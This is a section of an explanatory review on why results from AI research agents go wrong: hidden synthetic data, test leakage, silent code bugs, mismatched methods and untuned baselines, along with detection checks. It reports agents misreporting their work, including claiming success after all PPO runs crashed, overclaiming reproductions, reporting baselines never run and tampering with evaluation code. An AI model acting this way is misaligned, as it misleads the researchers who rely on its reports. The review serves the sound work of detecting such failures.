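Using a subset or synthetic data can be legitimate. Researchers often test code on a small sample, and a simulation is the right tool when they need to know the true answer. The error is to present the result as if it came from the full or real dataset. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers mentioned the substitution, and the AI Scientist's papers sometimes omitted it too.

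*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fabricated dataset" for cases where a paper names a dataset but the code generates synthetic data or loads only a minor part of the real one. The substitution may be a line such as `df = df.sample(1000)` left over from a trial run. It may also be a fallback that creates random rows if the real file is missing, in which case the program finishes normally whether it used the real file or the random rows.

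Agents have practical reasons to substitute data. Agent Laboratory stated in its logs that it used a synthetic dataset to speed up training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues also saw the AI Scientist invent datasets when its plan didn't specify one, even though real datasets were available. A shortcut taken for a trial run can then remain in the final experiment because no later step requires the agent to go back to the full data. Mock data can end up reported as findings in the same way, though that error occurs in the write-up.

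Synthetic data can also predetermine an experiment's result, even when the paper discloses their use. In one run from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to find which of several blood-based measures best predicts coronary artery disease. It had no patient records, so it wrote a program to simulate patients and assigned each one's disease status at random, using a probability it had defined itself. One measure, METS-IR, came out best because the agent had built its relationship with the disease into the simulation. Its advantage over the other measures was also small enough to be noise.

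The study calls this pattern circular validation and found it in 69.0% of 800 runs. The category also includes reliance on other unintended shortcuts, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents used synthetic data, let alone how often they did so without disclosing it. It suggests that agents very often test their ideas in settings where the ideas can't fail. Seventy of the 100 tasks were open-ended, with no external score against which to check the agent's own test.

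Outsiders often cannot check which data an agent used. Shen and colleagues examined 188 repositories released with AutoSOTA, the system that modifies published code to improve its results. They excluded 92, including 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They treat these cases as unverifiable, not as inconsistent. For about two in five repositories, then, nobody outside the project could rerun the experiment on the original materials.

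### Why 23 flagged papers can count as few

In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found that 23 of 135 papers (17%) had used held-out data in development. Yet Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who analysed the same verdicts, write that criteria for test-set leakage "almost never fire".

One reason is that Lee and colleagues count papers, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues count individual criteria, of which 469 out of 2,376 failed. If each of the 23 papers failed one leakage criterion, those failures would make up 1% of all criteria and 5% of failed criteria. The rate could be low even among criteria about handling test data. If each paper had three such criteria, 23 failures out of 405 would be under 6%, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe other kinds of failure as rare at rates of 5% and 8%.

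The two analyses also group the failures differently. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the grading scheme's headings, while Lee and colleagues sorted the recorded violations into categories they devised. For example, a paper that used evaluation data to choose a setting may have failed a criterion about keeping to the method stated in advance. Lee and colleagues could list that failure as misuse of held-out data, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues would count it as a mismatch between the write-up and the work, a group in which failures were common.

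The count by paper is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular paper, and the judge flagged about one in six. Every agent had between one and four flagged papers out of 15, too few for the differences between agents to mean much. GPT-6-Astra had one, although none of its papers contradicted its code.

Rates from other settings are scarce and hard to compare. Luo and colleagues found no peeking in 40 runs, but their agents received ready-made splits and so had little chance to mishandle duplicates, dates or revealing columns. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite Atinafu and Cohen (2026), who found that agents building machine-learning systems tamper with evaluation code or leak held-out data when they can. The leakage rate therefore depends partly on how much access the harness gives an agent to the test data.

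### Checks for each route

Most of these checks need the code and the data as well as the paper.

| Route | Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation or column selection on all rows | Shuffle the labels and rerun everything, including the preparation | Score stays well above chance |
| Duplicates or related records | Search for identical and near-identical rows; compare patient or source identifiers across the splits | Overlap; score drops when related rows stay together |
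| Future data | Compare the latest training date with the earliest test date; recompute the columns using only earlier records | Dates overlap; column values change |
| Column that encodes the answer | Test each column alone; find out when its value becomes known | One column predicts almost perfectly |
| Tuning on the test set | Count calls to the test file or grading service; score the final version once on fresh data | Many calls; lower score on the fresh data |
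| Pretraining contamination | Compare the test set's publication date with the model's training cut-off; write new items of equal difficulty | Score drops on the new items |
| Answers found online | Read the log of searches and downloaded pages | The agent opened the source paper or an answer file |
| Undisclosed subset or synthetic data | Compare row counts and file fingerprints with the supplied data; look for sampling and random-data commands | Different counts or files; score above a known ceiling |

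Shuffling the labels works well for the example with 5,000 random columns. Those labels were already meaningless, and a procedure that gets 3% error on meaningless labels is broken. The test can miss duplicates, because two copies of a row may receive different labels in the shuffle. It also misses a column such as `readmission_date`, because shuffling breaks the link between that column and the outcome. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that there is no leakage by other routes.

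Automated reviewers can help detect leakage if they see the code and logs as well as the paper. Luo and colleagues built a set of 200 agent-run projects, half of them with leaks. They planted the leaks by altering the code so that the training set included test rows, and changed the logs to match. A reviewer based on Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 45.5% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, no better than chance. With the code and logs as well, it classified 80% correctly, catching 83% of the leaks and wrongly flagging 22% of the clean projects.

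Those false alarms matter more when leaks are rarer than in the test. Suppose 17 papers in 100 have a leak, as in *Into the Unknown*. At the same error rates, the reviewer would flag about 14 of them and about 18 clean papers, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. The planted leaks were also fairly blatant. A subtler leak, such as a rolling average that includes the next two hours, may be harder to find.

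Simple text searches produce even more false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build AI agents, searched the files, call records and event logs from seven tasks for evaluation material that might have leaked to the models. The search program was deliberately oversensitive, and when people read all 348 hits in context, they found no real leaks. The program had flagged phrases such as "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had made up themselves.

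## Writing the code: silent bugs and methods that differ from their description

An exit code of 0 shows that a script finished without crashing, but not that its code was correct or matched the method in the paper. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an agent tried to reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning papers, 93% of the runs executed, but only 13 of the 30 passed the study's checks for a faithful experiment.

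A finished script is even weaker evidence of correct code when an agent wrote it. Agents usually keep running their code and fixing errors until the error messages stop, which leaves in place any bug that doesn't cause a crash.

### Four silent bugs

Each of these shortened examples, written with the Python libraries PyTorch and NumPy, runs to the end and prints a believable number.

```python
loader = DataLoader(test_set, batch_size=100, shuffle=True)
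preds = torch.cat([model(x).argmax(1) for x, _ in loader])
accuracy = (preds == test_set.labels).float().mean()
```

The loader supplies the test rows in random order, while `test_set.labels` keeps the order of the file, so the code compares each prediction with a random row's label. If the two classes are equally common, even a perfect classifier scores about 50%, and most people would notice. If 90% of the rows belong to one class, it scores about 82%, because two labels paired at random agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1². An agent could easily conclude that the model is mediocre and spend the rest of its budget tuning it.

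Code can also compute an average incorrectly without raising an error. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error over all rows, so the code should take the root last.

```python
rmse = np.mean([np.sqrt(np.mean((y - f(x))**2)) for x, y in batches])
```

This line computes the RMSE of each batch of rows and then averages the results. With equal-sized batches, that average cannot exceed the true RMSE and is usually below it. For two rows with errors of 1 and 3, in batches of one, it gives 2.00 instead of 2.24. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the score is about 20% too low with batches of one row and 6% too low with batches of four. With large, well-mixed batches, the bug has almost no effect. If a new method needs more memory than the baseline and the agent therefore scores it in smaller batches, the bug alone makes the new method's score look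 a few per cent better.

```python
class Net(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.encoder = Encoder()
        self.gate = Gate()        # the paper's new component
        self.head = nn.Linear(64, 2)

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.head(self.encoder(x))
```

PyTorch runs `forward` on every input, and here `forward` skips the gate. The gate still appears in the code, the printed model summary and the parameter count. The network therefore works the same way as one without a gate, and any difference between their scores comes from chance, such as the random starting weights.

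```python
try:
    model.load_state_dict(torch.load("pretrained.pt"))
except Exception:
    print("Could not load weights, continuing")
```

If the file is missing or damaged, the model keeps its random starting weights and the experiment continues. The only trace is one line in a log that may have thousands. In one repository, Shen and colleagues found that the file of trained weights was a web page saved under the weights file's name. Their audit recorded the result as blocked, but with the handler above, the program would have continued with an untrained network.

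A fallback inside the method under study can also go unnoticed. Yu and colleagues' agent reproduced a paper on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. When the lookup failed, the model answered from memory and got 1.8% of the questions exactly right, against 42.1% when the lookup worked. A drop that large is hard to miss, but if the lookup had failed on only one question in ten, the overall score would have been about 38%, which looks like an ordinary result for a slightly weaker method.

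### Bugs and substitutions

In all four examples, the code fails to do what its author meant. In a substitution, the code does what the agent meant, but it implements a simpler or different method from the one the paper describes. Tests that an agent writes for its own code can therefore catch bugs but will normally miss substitutions.

Bugs and substitutions also require different corrections. A bug usually makes the result worthless until someone fixes the code and reruns the experiment. After a substitution, the result may still be a correct measurement of the simpler method that was built. In that case, correcting the paper's description is enough, if the simpler method is still of interest.

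Telling the two apart requires the trace log or the agent's notes, which may record, for example, that the agent replaced a component because it was too slow. Without them, a reader can establish only that the text and code differ, and most audits record only that. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found such mismatches in 90 of the 135 papers. Lee and colleagues also read the agents' logs and list "self-directed scope reduction" among the recurring weaknesses, so at least some of the mismatches probably came from agents deciding to do less.

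Some errors fall between silent bugs and methods that differ from their description. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, each of which required a function that computed the answer to within 5%. In some responses, the model named the right formula or parameter but used a different one in the code. Models also used standard solutions that didn't fit the conditions of the problem, even when the problem statement explicitly excluded them. The strongest model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored 97.6%, and the weakest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 41.1%. A leading model therefore seldom gets a short, fully specified calculation wrong, but research code is longer, and the paper it is based on usually leaves choices open.

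### The AutoSOTA repositories

The best evidence on agents that modify existing research code comes from AutoSOTA. Shen and colleagues built an automated auditor called ReAgent and tested it on the 96 of 188 repositories that had enough material to check. To create an answer key, they also audited all 96 themselves. Three Claude models proposed problems, three of the researchers verified each one, and the team rechecked the repositories where the models had found nothing. The counts below come from this manual audit and cover problems visible without running the code.

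| Type of inconsistency | What it means | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive discrepancy | The component exists and runs, but its main steps differ from the description | 10 |
| Omitted implementation | The repository doesn't contain the described method | 4 |
| Shell implementation | The component exists, but the program bypasses it or never calls it | 1 |
| Data or label leakage | Test data or answers reach training, tuning or the choice of seed | 7 |
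| Fabricated settings | Reported settings are missing from the code or fixed at other values | 4 |
| Hard-coded results | A script contains the reported figure instead of computing it | 1 |
| Fabricated dataset | Synthetic data, or a small part of the real data, under the real name | 0 |
| Other | Missing dependencies, undocumented choices, exposed passwords or keys | 6 |

At least one problem appeared in 28 repositories (29%). The seven named types account for at most 27 of these, so at least one repository had only a problem from the "other" row. The first three rows, where the method itself is wrong or absent, cover at most 15 repositories (16%), far below the rate in *Into the Unknown*. This is probably because AutoSOTA edits code that already works, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* had to write a whole new study and describe all of it.

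Shen and colleagues then checked which repositories could reproduce their reported scores. Of the 33 that could, eight (24%) had an inconsistency between the report and the code, compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). With numbers this small, the gap could easily be chance. In this sample, knowing that a repository reproduced its score was little help in predicting whether its code matched its description.

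One of the mislabelled improvements concerns IHDP, a standard dataset for testing methods that estimate how much a treatment helps each person. Its outcomes are simulated, so the true effect for each person is known. The error measure, PEHE, is based on the squared gap between estimated and true effects. The AutoSOTA report stated that "propensity-feature augmentation", combined with robust ensembling, had reduced PEHE by 16%, from 0.1829 to 0.1539.

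A propensity is the estimated probability that a person receives the treatment, given their other characteristics. Adding it as a feature means giving the model one more input column. The code contained a different technique based on an S-learner, which fits a single model to everybody and treats the treatment as an ordinary input. In outline:

```python
# named in the report: propensity as an extra column
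p = propensity_model.predict_proba(X)[:, 1]
X_aug = np.column_stack([X, p])

# an S-learner: predict with and without treatment, then subtract
m.fit(np.column_stack([X, t]), y)
effect = (m.predict(np.column_stack([X, ones]))
          - m.predict(np.column_stack([X, zeros])))
```

An S-learner never estimates who is likely to receive the treatment. The 0.1539 may be genuine, but it is not evidence about propensity features, so a researcher who relied on this report to add them to another model would have no basis for doing so. The pipeline works, so rerunning it can't expose the error in the report's description.

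An agent can also write sound code and get a correct result but explain it wrongly. *Position* (2026) calls this failure "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". It describes coding agents that tried to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 8 of 28 attempts, they reached a result that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. Reading the code would settle the IHDP case, but this kind of wrong explanation shows up only when someone changes the conditions.

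### Thirty reproductions of well-known papers

Yu and colleagues worked with papers whose correct results are familiar, such as those that introduced the language model BERT and the image network ResNet. Their harness, ABE-Ralph, turns each paper into a written contract that lists the required components, datasets, comparisons and expected scores. It then checks the numbers, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code. Seventeen of the 30 runs failed, many for more than one reason:

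- Sixteen were incomplete, with a dataset, comparison or condition missing.
- Six changed the experimental protocol without saying so.
- Five lost the core of the method or of the comparison.
- Four reached the opposite conclusion from the paper because the agent ran the experiment on too small a scale.
- Two used file names or labels that the checker didn't recognise.

The total of 17 includes both serious and trivial failures. Four of the runs were merely incomplete, and a fifth had missing data and an unexpected file name. The 11 runs that changed the protocol or lost the core of the method or comparison are more relevant here.

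In the reproduction of ColBERT, a search method, the agent left out "hard negatives", the wrong documents that closely resemble right ones. Without them in training, the model failed to separate relevant from irrelevant passages. For PEGASUS, a summarisation model, a download error kept the agent from loading the pretrained weights, so it trained the model from scratch for three passes over 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then scored 55% below a rival that it beats in the original paper. In the reproduction of PPO, a method for learning by trial and error, all nine planned runs on simulated walking and running robots crashed. The agent still reported success at continuous control, based on a simple pole-balancing task with only discrete moves.

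Only the PPO case involves a plainly false statement. The PEGASUS run would have been acceptable as a small-scale experiment if the report had mentioned the missing weights. Limited hardware explains much of the rest. For example, one contract specifies 18 hours of computing time on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

The rates are rough. ABE-Ralph is designed to prevent these shortcuts, so an agent without it might do worse. The harness also assigns failure types partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" and "substituted", which would miss a substitution the agent never mentioned. The paper also describes some runs inconsistently. In one passage, the retrieval experiment replaced its text generator with a string lookup, and in another, the generator answered from memory.

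### How often agents get research code right

In the first independent test of the AI Scientist, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system with GPT-4o on a small film-recommendation program. Five of the twelve ideas never ran because the system couldn't repair its own coding errors, and it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. Its edits were also small. The first revision added an average of 529 characters to a 6,260-character program, and the fifth added 21.

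One of the experiments that did run, a test of e-fold, contains a textbook silent bug. E-fold is a variant of ordinary (k-fold) cross-validation that saves energy by dividing the data into fewer parts. The AI Scientist planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its code kept the number at 2 throughout. It also didn't rerun ordinary k-fold for comparison, so e-fold appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because e-fold only measures a model and can't improve it.

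In 2025, 42% of the experiments failed to run, compared with about 7% in Yu and colleagues' reproductions. The tasks differ, but if crashes are becoming rarer, a finished run is weaker evidence than it used to be that the experiment was done correctly.

Early on, agents also left out required parts of a method. *EXP-Bench* (2025) found that they omitted label smoothing, for example, which keeps a classifier from becoming overconfident. A training program still runs without errors when label smoothing is missing.

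The largest recent measurement comes from Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*. They took 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, fixed one result to reproduce in each, and gave four agents one attempt per paper. Success depended heavily on what the original researchers had released:

| What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Run released code with trained weights | 41% |
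| Train the model with released code | 27% |
| Write the method from the paper's description | 15% |

The most common process failure, found in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without ever checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. When successful agents had to rebuild a component, they compared it with a quantity in the paper before running the full experiment. Small trial runs were much less informative, presumably because they mostly show that the code doesn't crash. Agents made them in 62% of the successful runs and 49% of the failed ones.

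DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents, was inconsistent about checking its substitute code. On one paper it rewrote a scoring program that needed too much memory and checked the new version against the original. On another it replaced a missing software package with its own version without validating it, and the grader rejected the result.

Agents also misjudged their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the best current agents would probably do better. Some misses were not coding errors. In 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but its result fell outside the permitted range, perhaps because of different hardware or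 random seeds.

*From Reproduction to Replication* isolates the effect of missing code by deleting functions from papers' working programs and asking agents to rewrite them. Success falls rapidly as more functions are deleted. Agents do considerably better with five attempts than with one, so they can often write the correct code, but not reliably in a single attempt.

*SWE-bench Science* (2026) tests stronger models on repairs to scientific software. It counts 71 errors by GPT-5.6-Sol over 119 tasks and 62 by Claude Opus 5, of which four were technical failures during running or scoring. For Opus 5, 24 errors came from missing or misapplied scientific knowledge and 21 from incomplete repairs. Leading systems had passed 76% by May 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses ordinary software faults, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). The two tests aren't directly comparable, but general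 programming skill evidently doesn't fully carry over to scientific software.

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports a much better result. A coding agent worked on four papers, three times each, without access to the original code. All twelve runs finished, and the agent matched all 158 claims it had set out to reproduce. The harness accepted the work as complete only after the agent had recorded, for each claim, the run, the code and settings behind it, and a comparison with the paper. Hans and Bilionis adopted these rules because agents with only a prompt sometimes presented copied figures or the results of substitute methods as replications. But the agent itself chose the claims and set the standard for a match, and it divided the same paper into different claims on different runs, so the perfect score is less impressive than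 it sounds. The result does show that agents can rebuild some methods from a paper alone when they have to account for every result.

### Tests that expose silent bugs

The most useful test is a tiny case with a known answer. One way to test the scoring code is to put the correct label in the first column of the test data and replace the model with a function that returns that column. Accuracy must then be 100%, so the misaligned loader, which gives about 82%, fails. For RMSE, two rows with errors of 1 and 3 should give 2.24 whatever the batch size. When an agent rebuilds a published method, the known answer can come from the paper, for instance the number of parameters in a layer.

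Shuffling the labels also helps. Earlier, this test meant retraining on shuffled labels to look for leakage. A quicker version keeps the trained model and shuffles the test labels just before scoring. A good score should then drop sharply. If it barely changes, the predictions were already unrelated to the labels, either because the rows were misaligned or because an error handler had filled in the same default prediction everywhere.

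Removing a component shows whether it does anything. For the unused gate, the obvious method is to delete it and rerun, but this can mislead. Creating the gate uses up random numbers, so deleting it changes the starting weights of the layers created after it, and the score shifts slightly even though the gate never ran. It is safer to leave the gate in place and make it return its input unchanged. If every prediction stays identical, the program wasn't using it. PyTorch can also list the parameters that played no part in a training step:

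```python
loss.backward()
print([name for name, p in net.named_parameters() if p.grad is None])
```

The list will include any layers that the agent froze on purpose, but the paper's new component shouldn't be on it.

Finally, a network should be able to memorise one small batch. The test is to train it on 16 distinct rows until the error is close to zero, with dropout and anything else that deliberately hinders memorisation switched off. If the error stays high, something in the training code is probably broken: the optimiser may not be updating the weights, or the labels may be matched to different rows on each pass. A low error is weaker evidence that the code is right, because the network without its gate will also memorise 16 rows, as will one whose pretrained weights never loaded. The simplest remedy for the unloaded weights is to delete the error handler so that the program crashes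 when loading fails.

A substituted method can pass the tiny-case, shuffled-label and single-batch tests because its code works, but the removal test can expose it. Anyone who tried to switch off the propensity column in the IHDP code would have found that the column didn't exist.

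## Setting up the baselines

Clean data and correct code make a single method's score trustworthy, but a claim of improvement also depends on the baseline's score. Any error in that score changes the claimed gain by the same amount. Suppose a new method scores 86% and the baseline would score 85% if the agent ran it properly. If the agent runs the baseline incorrectly and it scores 82%, the claimed gain is four points instead of one.

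Agents are probably less likely to notice a fault in a baseline than one in their own method. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* keeps editing its code until it beats the baseline. In a loop like that, the agent keeps debugging if a bug lowers the new method's score, but can stop early if the bug lowers the baseline's score instead.

### What a fair comparison requires

The two methods should differ only in the idea under test, which in practice means five things:

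- Both methods train and test on the same rows. A scientist who reviewed one task for *Into the Unknown* added this rule by hand: the agent's model of atomic forces and the established model had to use exactly the same training set.
- The same code computes both scores. Two programs can both report "F1", a common score for classifiers, but average it differently over the classes.
- Both methods get comparable compute. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to beat the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. On a carbon-forecasting benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the error by 14.7% with an ensemble of 14 models, which took about 49 GPU-hours to train. The published model takes 4.5.
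- Both methods get comparable tuning, which means trying different settings and keeping those that work best on the validation set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and compute as the new method.
- The comparison includes the strongest relevant rival. The textbook recommends a ladder of baselines, from hand-written rules to strong recent algorithms. Beating a hand-written rule shows that learning helps at all, but only a win over a strong algorithm is evidence for a new one.

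*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on algorithm design, enforces most of these conditions. Its baseline is the code already in the repository. On tasks that involve training, that code runs with the same hardware, 12-hour limit and evaluator as the agent's version. The final runs therefore have equal conditions, but the tuning is unequal because the agent can revise its code, while the repository's code stays as its developers left it.

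### How an agent's baseline goes wrong

An agent may tune its own method carefully but run the baseline only once, with a software library's default settings. Defaults are a compromise across many datasets and can be far from the best choice for a particular one. A reader can see the imbalance in the configuration files if they hold dozens of versions of the new method and one of the baseline.

If the baseline has no working public code, the agent has to write its own version, which may be worse than the original. In the RECLAIM tests described earlier, even the best agent usually failed at this, and many of the failed versions would have been easy to beat. Comparing a reimplementation's score on the original dataset with the published score usually reveals whether it is too weak.

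A baseline can be misconfigured even when the agent runs its original code. For example, a pretrained image network may expect pixel values between 0 and 1. If the agent's data loader supplies values up to 255, the network still runs but its predictions are worse. The new method is unaffected because the agent wrote the loader to suit it.

Copying the baseline's score from a paper avoids these faults, but the paper may have used a different protocol, such as another split, a larger training set or an average over several predictions per image. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) deals with this by separating "matched baselines", which ran under the same controlled conditions, from "contextual references" such as leaderboard scores. A contextual reference can show whether a result is in a plausible range, but not which method is better.

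Competing methods may also be outdated or missing from the comparison. In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues found that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. Jr. AI Scientist drew a similar objection in 2025, when a reviewer wrote that the paper compared its method only with the starting baseline. Its developers agreed, and replied that autonomous systems could not yet choose competing methods and reproduce them accurately without a person.

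A baseline run can end too soon. For example, a time limit may stop it after 10 passes through the training data, while the new method gets 100. If the baseline's validation error was still falling when it stopped, its score understates how well it can perform. Stopping both methods after 10 passes doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a method that learns slowly may score worse at that point but better after more training.

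### Twenty configurations against one

Suppose an agent invents a classifier and tries it with every combination of five learning rates and four levels of dropout, 20 configurations in all. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. The agent runs the baseline once, with its default learning rate of 0.001 and no dropout, and gets 84.0% on the validation set.

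The table shows what would have happened if the baseline had also received 20 configurations. The numbers are made up, and each is the best validation accuracy among the four dropout levels.

| Learning rate | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| 0.0003 | **87.1%** | 84.9% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.003 | 84.4% | **86.8%** |
| 0.01 | 79.8% | 83.5% |

The agent compares 87.1% with the untuned baseline's 84.0% and reports a gain of 3.1 points. With equal tuning, the baseline reaches 86.8% and the gain shrinks to 0.3 points, or six rows in a validation set of 2,000. The other 2.8 points came from leaving the baseline untuned.

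Two methods can have identical settings and still be unequally tuned. At a learning rate of 0.0003, which suits the new method best, the baseline reaches only 84.9%, and the new method appears to be 2.2 points better.

Equal numbers of configurations don't guarantee equal effort either. If a run of the new method takes ten times as long as a run of the baseline, 20 runs of each use very different amounts of compute. An agent also tunes its method every time it makes an edit, looks at the validation score and keeps the edit if the score went up. Those trials count as tuning effort, even if the paper mentions only the last 20 runs.

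Zhong and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on six of their benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 its usual time and hardware but allowed it only to tune the published model's existing settings, using standard search algorithms. The table compares the resulting gains over the published model's score with those of the unrestricted agent, averaged over four runs.

| Benchmark | How the source paper set the published model | Gain, unrestricted agent | Gain, tuning only |
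|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | Tuned on validation data | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | Fixed settings | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | Fixed settings | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Systematic search | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Systematic search | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Systematic search | 47.9% | 4.6% |

On DART-Eval and TIDMAD, tuning alone produced nearly half of the agent's gain, so a paper that credited all of it to a new design would greatly overstate the design's effect. On the last three benchmarks, tuning produced only about a tenth of the gain. The original researchers had already tuned the Mars-Bench and PFDelta models, but a new search still improved them by more than 4%.

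A similar question applies to *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), in which agents built a system for retrieving telecom support tickets. The best system from 17 runs ranked the right ticket first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 20.0% for a standard fine-tuned version of the same language model, MPNet. If the standard version was not tuned thoroughly, a better training recipe may account for only part of that gap.

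### How often agents get the baseline wrong

Open-weight models wrote 12 of the 15 *Into the Unknown* papers with misreported baselines. Kimi K3 wrote five, GLM-5.3 four and DeepSeek-V4-Pro three. Claude Opus 5 wrote two of the others and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one.

Agents failed to reproduce the baseline as the task required far more often than they misreported it. Lee and colleagues report this failure in at least 69 of the 135 papers, including 11 of 15 by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 11 of 15 by GLM-5.3. Agents that never misreported a baseline also failed in this way, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in eight papers each and GPT-6-Astra in five. A paper can truthfully describe a baseline run that is inadequate for a fair comparison, so counting only misreported results greatly understates the problem.

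Instructions alone don't prevent baseline errors. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to include at least two meaningful baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, and to give every method the same compute and tuning. One of the agents, Kimi Code, still reported results for baselines it had never run.

Whether a method beats its baseline can also depend on which of two reasonable protocols the agent uses. On one *Into the Unknown* task, GPT-5.6-Sol's method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but lost when fitted to the full dataset. It also did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged these shortfalls, but a paper that gave only the 80/20 result would have shown a clear win.

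The clearest case of an advantage disappearing involves a research system rather than a method that an agent invented. ShinkaEvolve searches for better programs by having language models rewrite earlier ones, which it selects for both quality and variety. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared it with two much simpler procedures on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. The first procedure, which asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three.

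Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact tally is uncertain. Still, the results give little reason to think that the elaborate selection procedure helps. They also found that the prompt can bias a comparison. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A rival that didn't receive the hints would look worse for reasons unrelated to its search method.

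None of the large audits described earlier retuned the baselines in agents' papers, so it is unknown what share of the reported gains would remain if the baselines were tuned as much as the agents' own methods.

### When the published score is the weak baseline

A system built to beat published scores, such as AutoSOTA, usually starts from the original code, so it avoids a poor reimplementation but inherits any weakness in the published method. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Opus nearly doubled the score for detecting cones in images of Mars, from 16.5 to 30.4, by replacing the RetinaNet detector with Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, two years before RetinaNet. The improvement is useful for finding cones on Mars, but it mainly shows that the published model was a poor choice for the task.

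Ten of the 20 published models in these tests had fixed settings with no reported tuning. Zhong and colleagues also wrote add-on instructions for the agents, which raised Opus's average gain from 10.4% to 20.1%. The instructions forbid agents from tuning the baseline or running it with several seeds. That makes sense if the only goal is a better model, but it leaves unclear how much of the larger gain could have come from tuning alone. The tuning-only experiment covers runs without the add-on instructions.

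Simple methods can match published scores surprisingly often. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. They had Claude Opus 5 build a reasonable baseline for each task without pretrained weights or a GPU, and measured its strength as

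strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial)

where "trivial" is the score of a predictor that, for instance, always names the most common class. If the trivial predictor scores 50%, the published method 90% and the baseline 88%, the strength is 38/40, or 95%.

The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. Not all the baselines were simple, since the agent could train neural networks. Some tasks were also imperfect reconstructions of the originals. But on about a third of these tasks, an agent trying to beat the published score could have matched or passed it without a new idea.

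### Checks on a baseline

The most informative check is to reproduce a published result before changing anything. Zhong and colleagues accepted a benchmark only after their rerun matched the paper's result within a set tolerance. For three benchmarks, they had to add a training pipeline that the original release lacked, and for two they had to split a new validation set from the training data. If the published score is 86.5% and the rerun gives 84.0%, a new method that scores 86.0% beats the rerun but not the published score, and the paper should report both baseline scores. A baseline that has been reproduced successfully still needs tuning on a new dataset, because the original settings may be wrong for it.

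The agent should log the tuning budget for every method, including the number of configurations, the ranges searched, the compute used and the rule for choosing the winner. In the textbook's example of a good statement, all algorithms received 30 validation runs across three scenarios, and the final test used fixed settings. The agent should also log where in its range each winning setting lay. If the baseline's best learning rate was the highest one tried, the search range was probably too narrow.

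A harness can grade tuning effort automatically. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes one in which a language model rates the tuning in each program from 0 (none) to 3 (extensive), and the harness uses the rating to steer the agent's search. Rating the baseline's code on the same scale would show when an extensively tuned method is being compared with an untuned baseline.

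The strongest protection is to have the baseline tuned by another person or by a separate agent whose only goal is to make the baseline score as high as possible. This agent needs the training data, the metric and the same budget, but should not have access to the test labels. It may not need to know much about the study. When Ellington and colleagues withheld the paper's text on nine tasks, the median strength of the baselines fell only from 0.88 to about 0.83.

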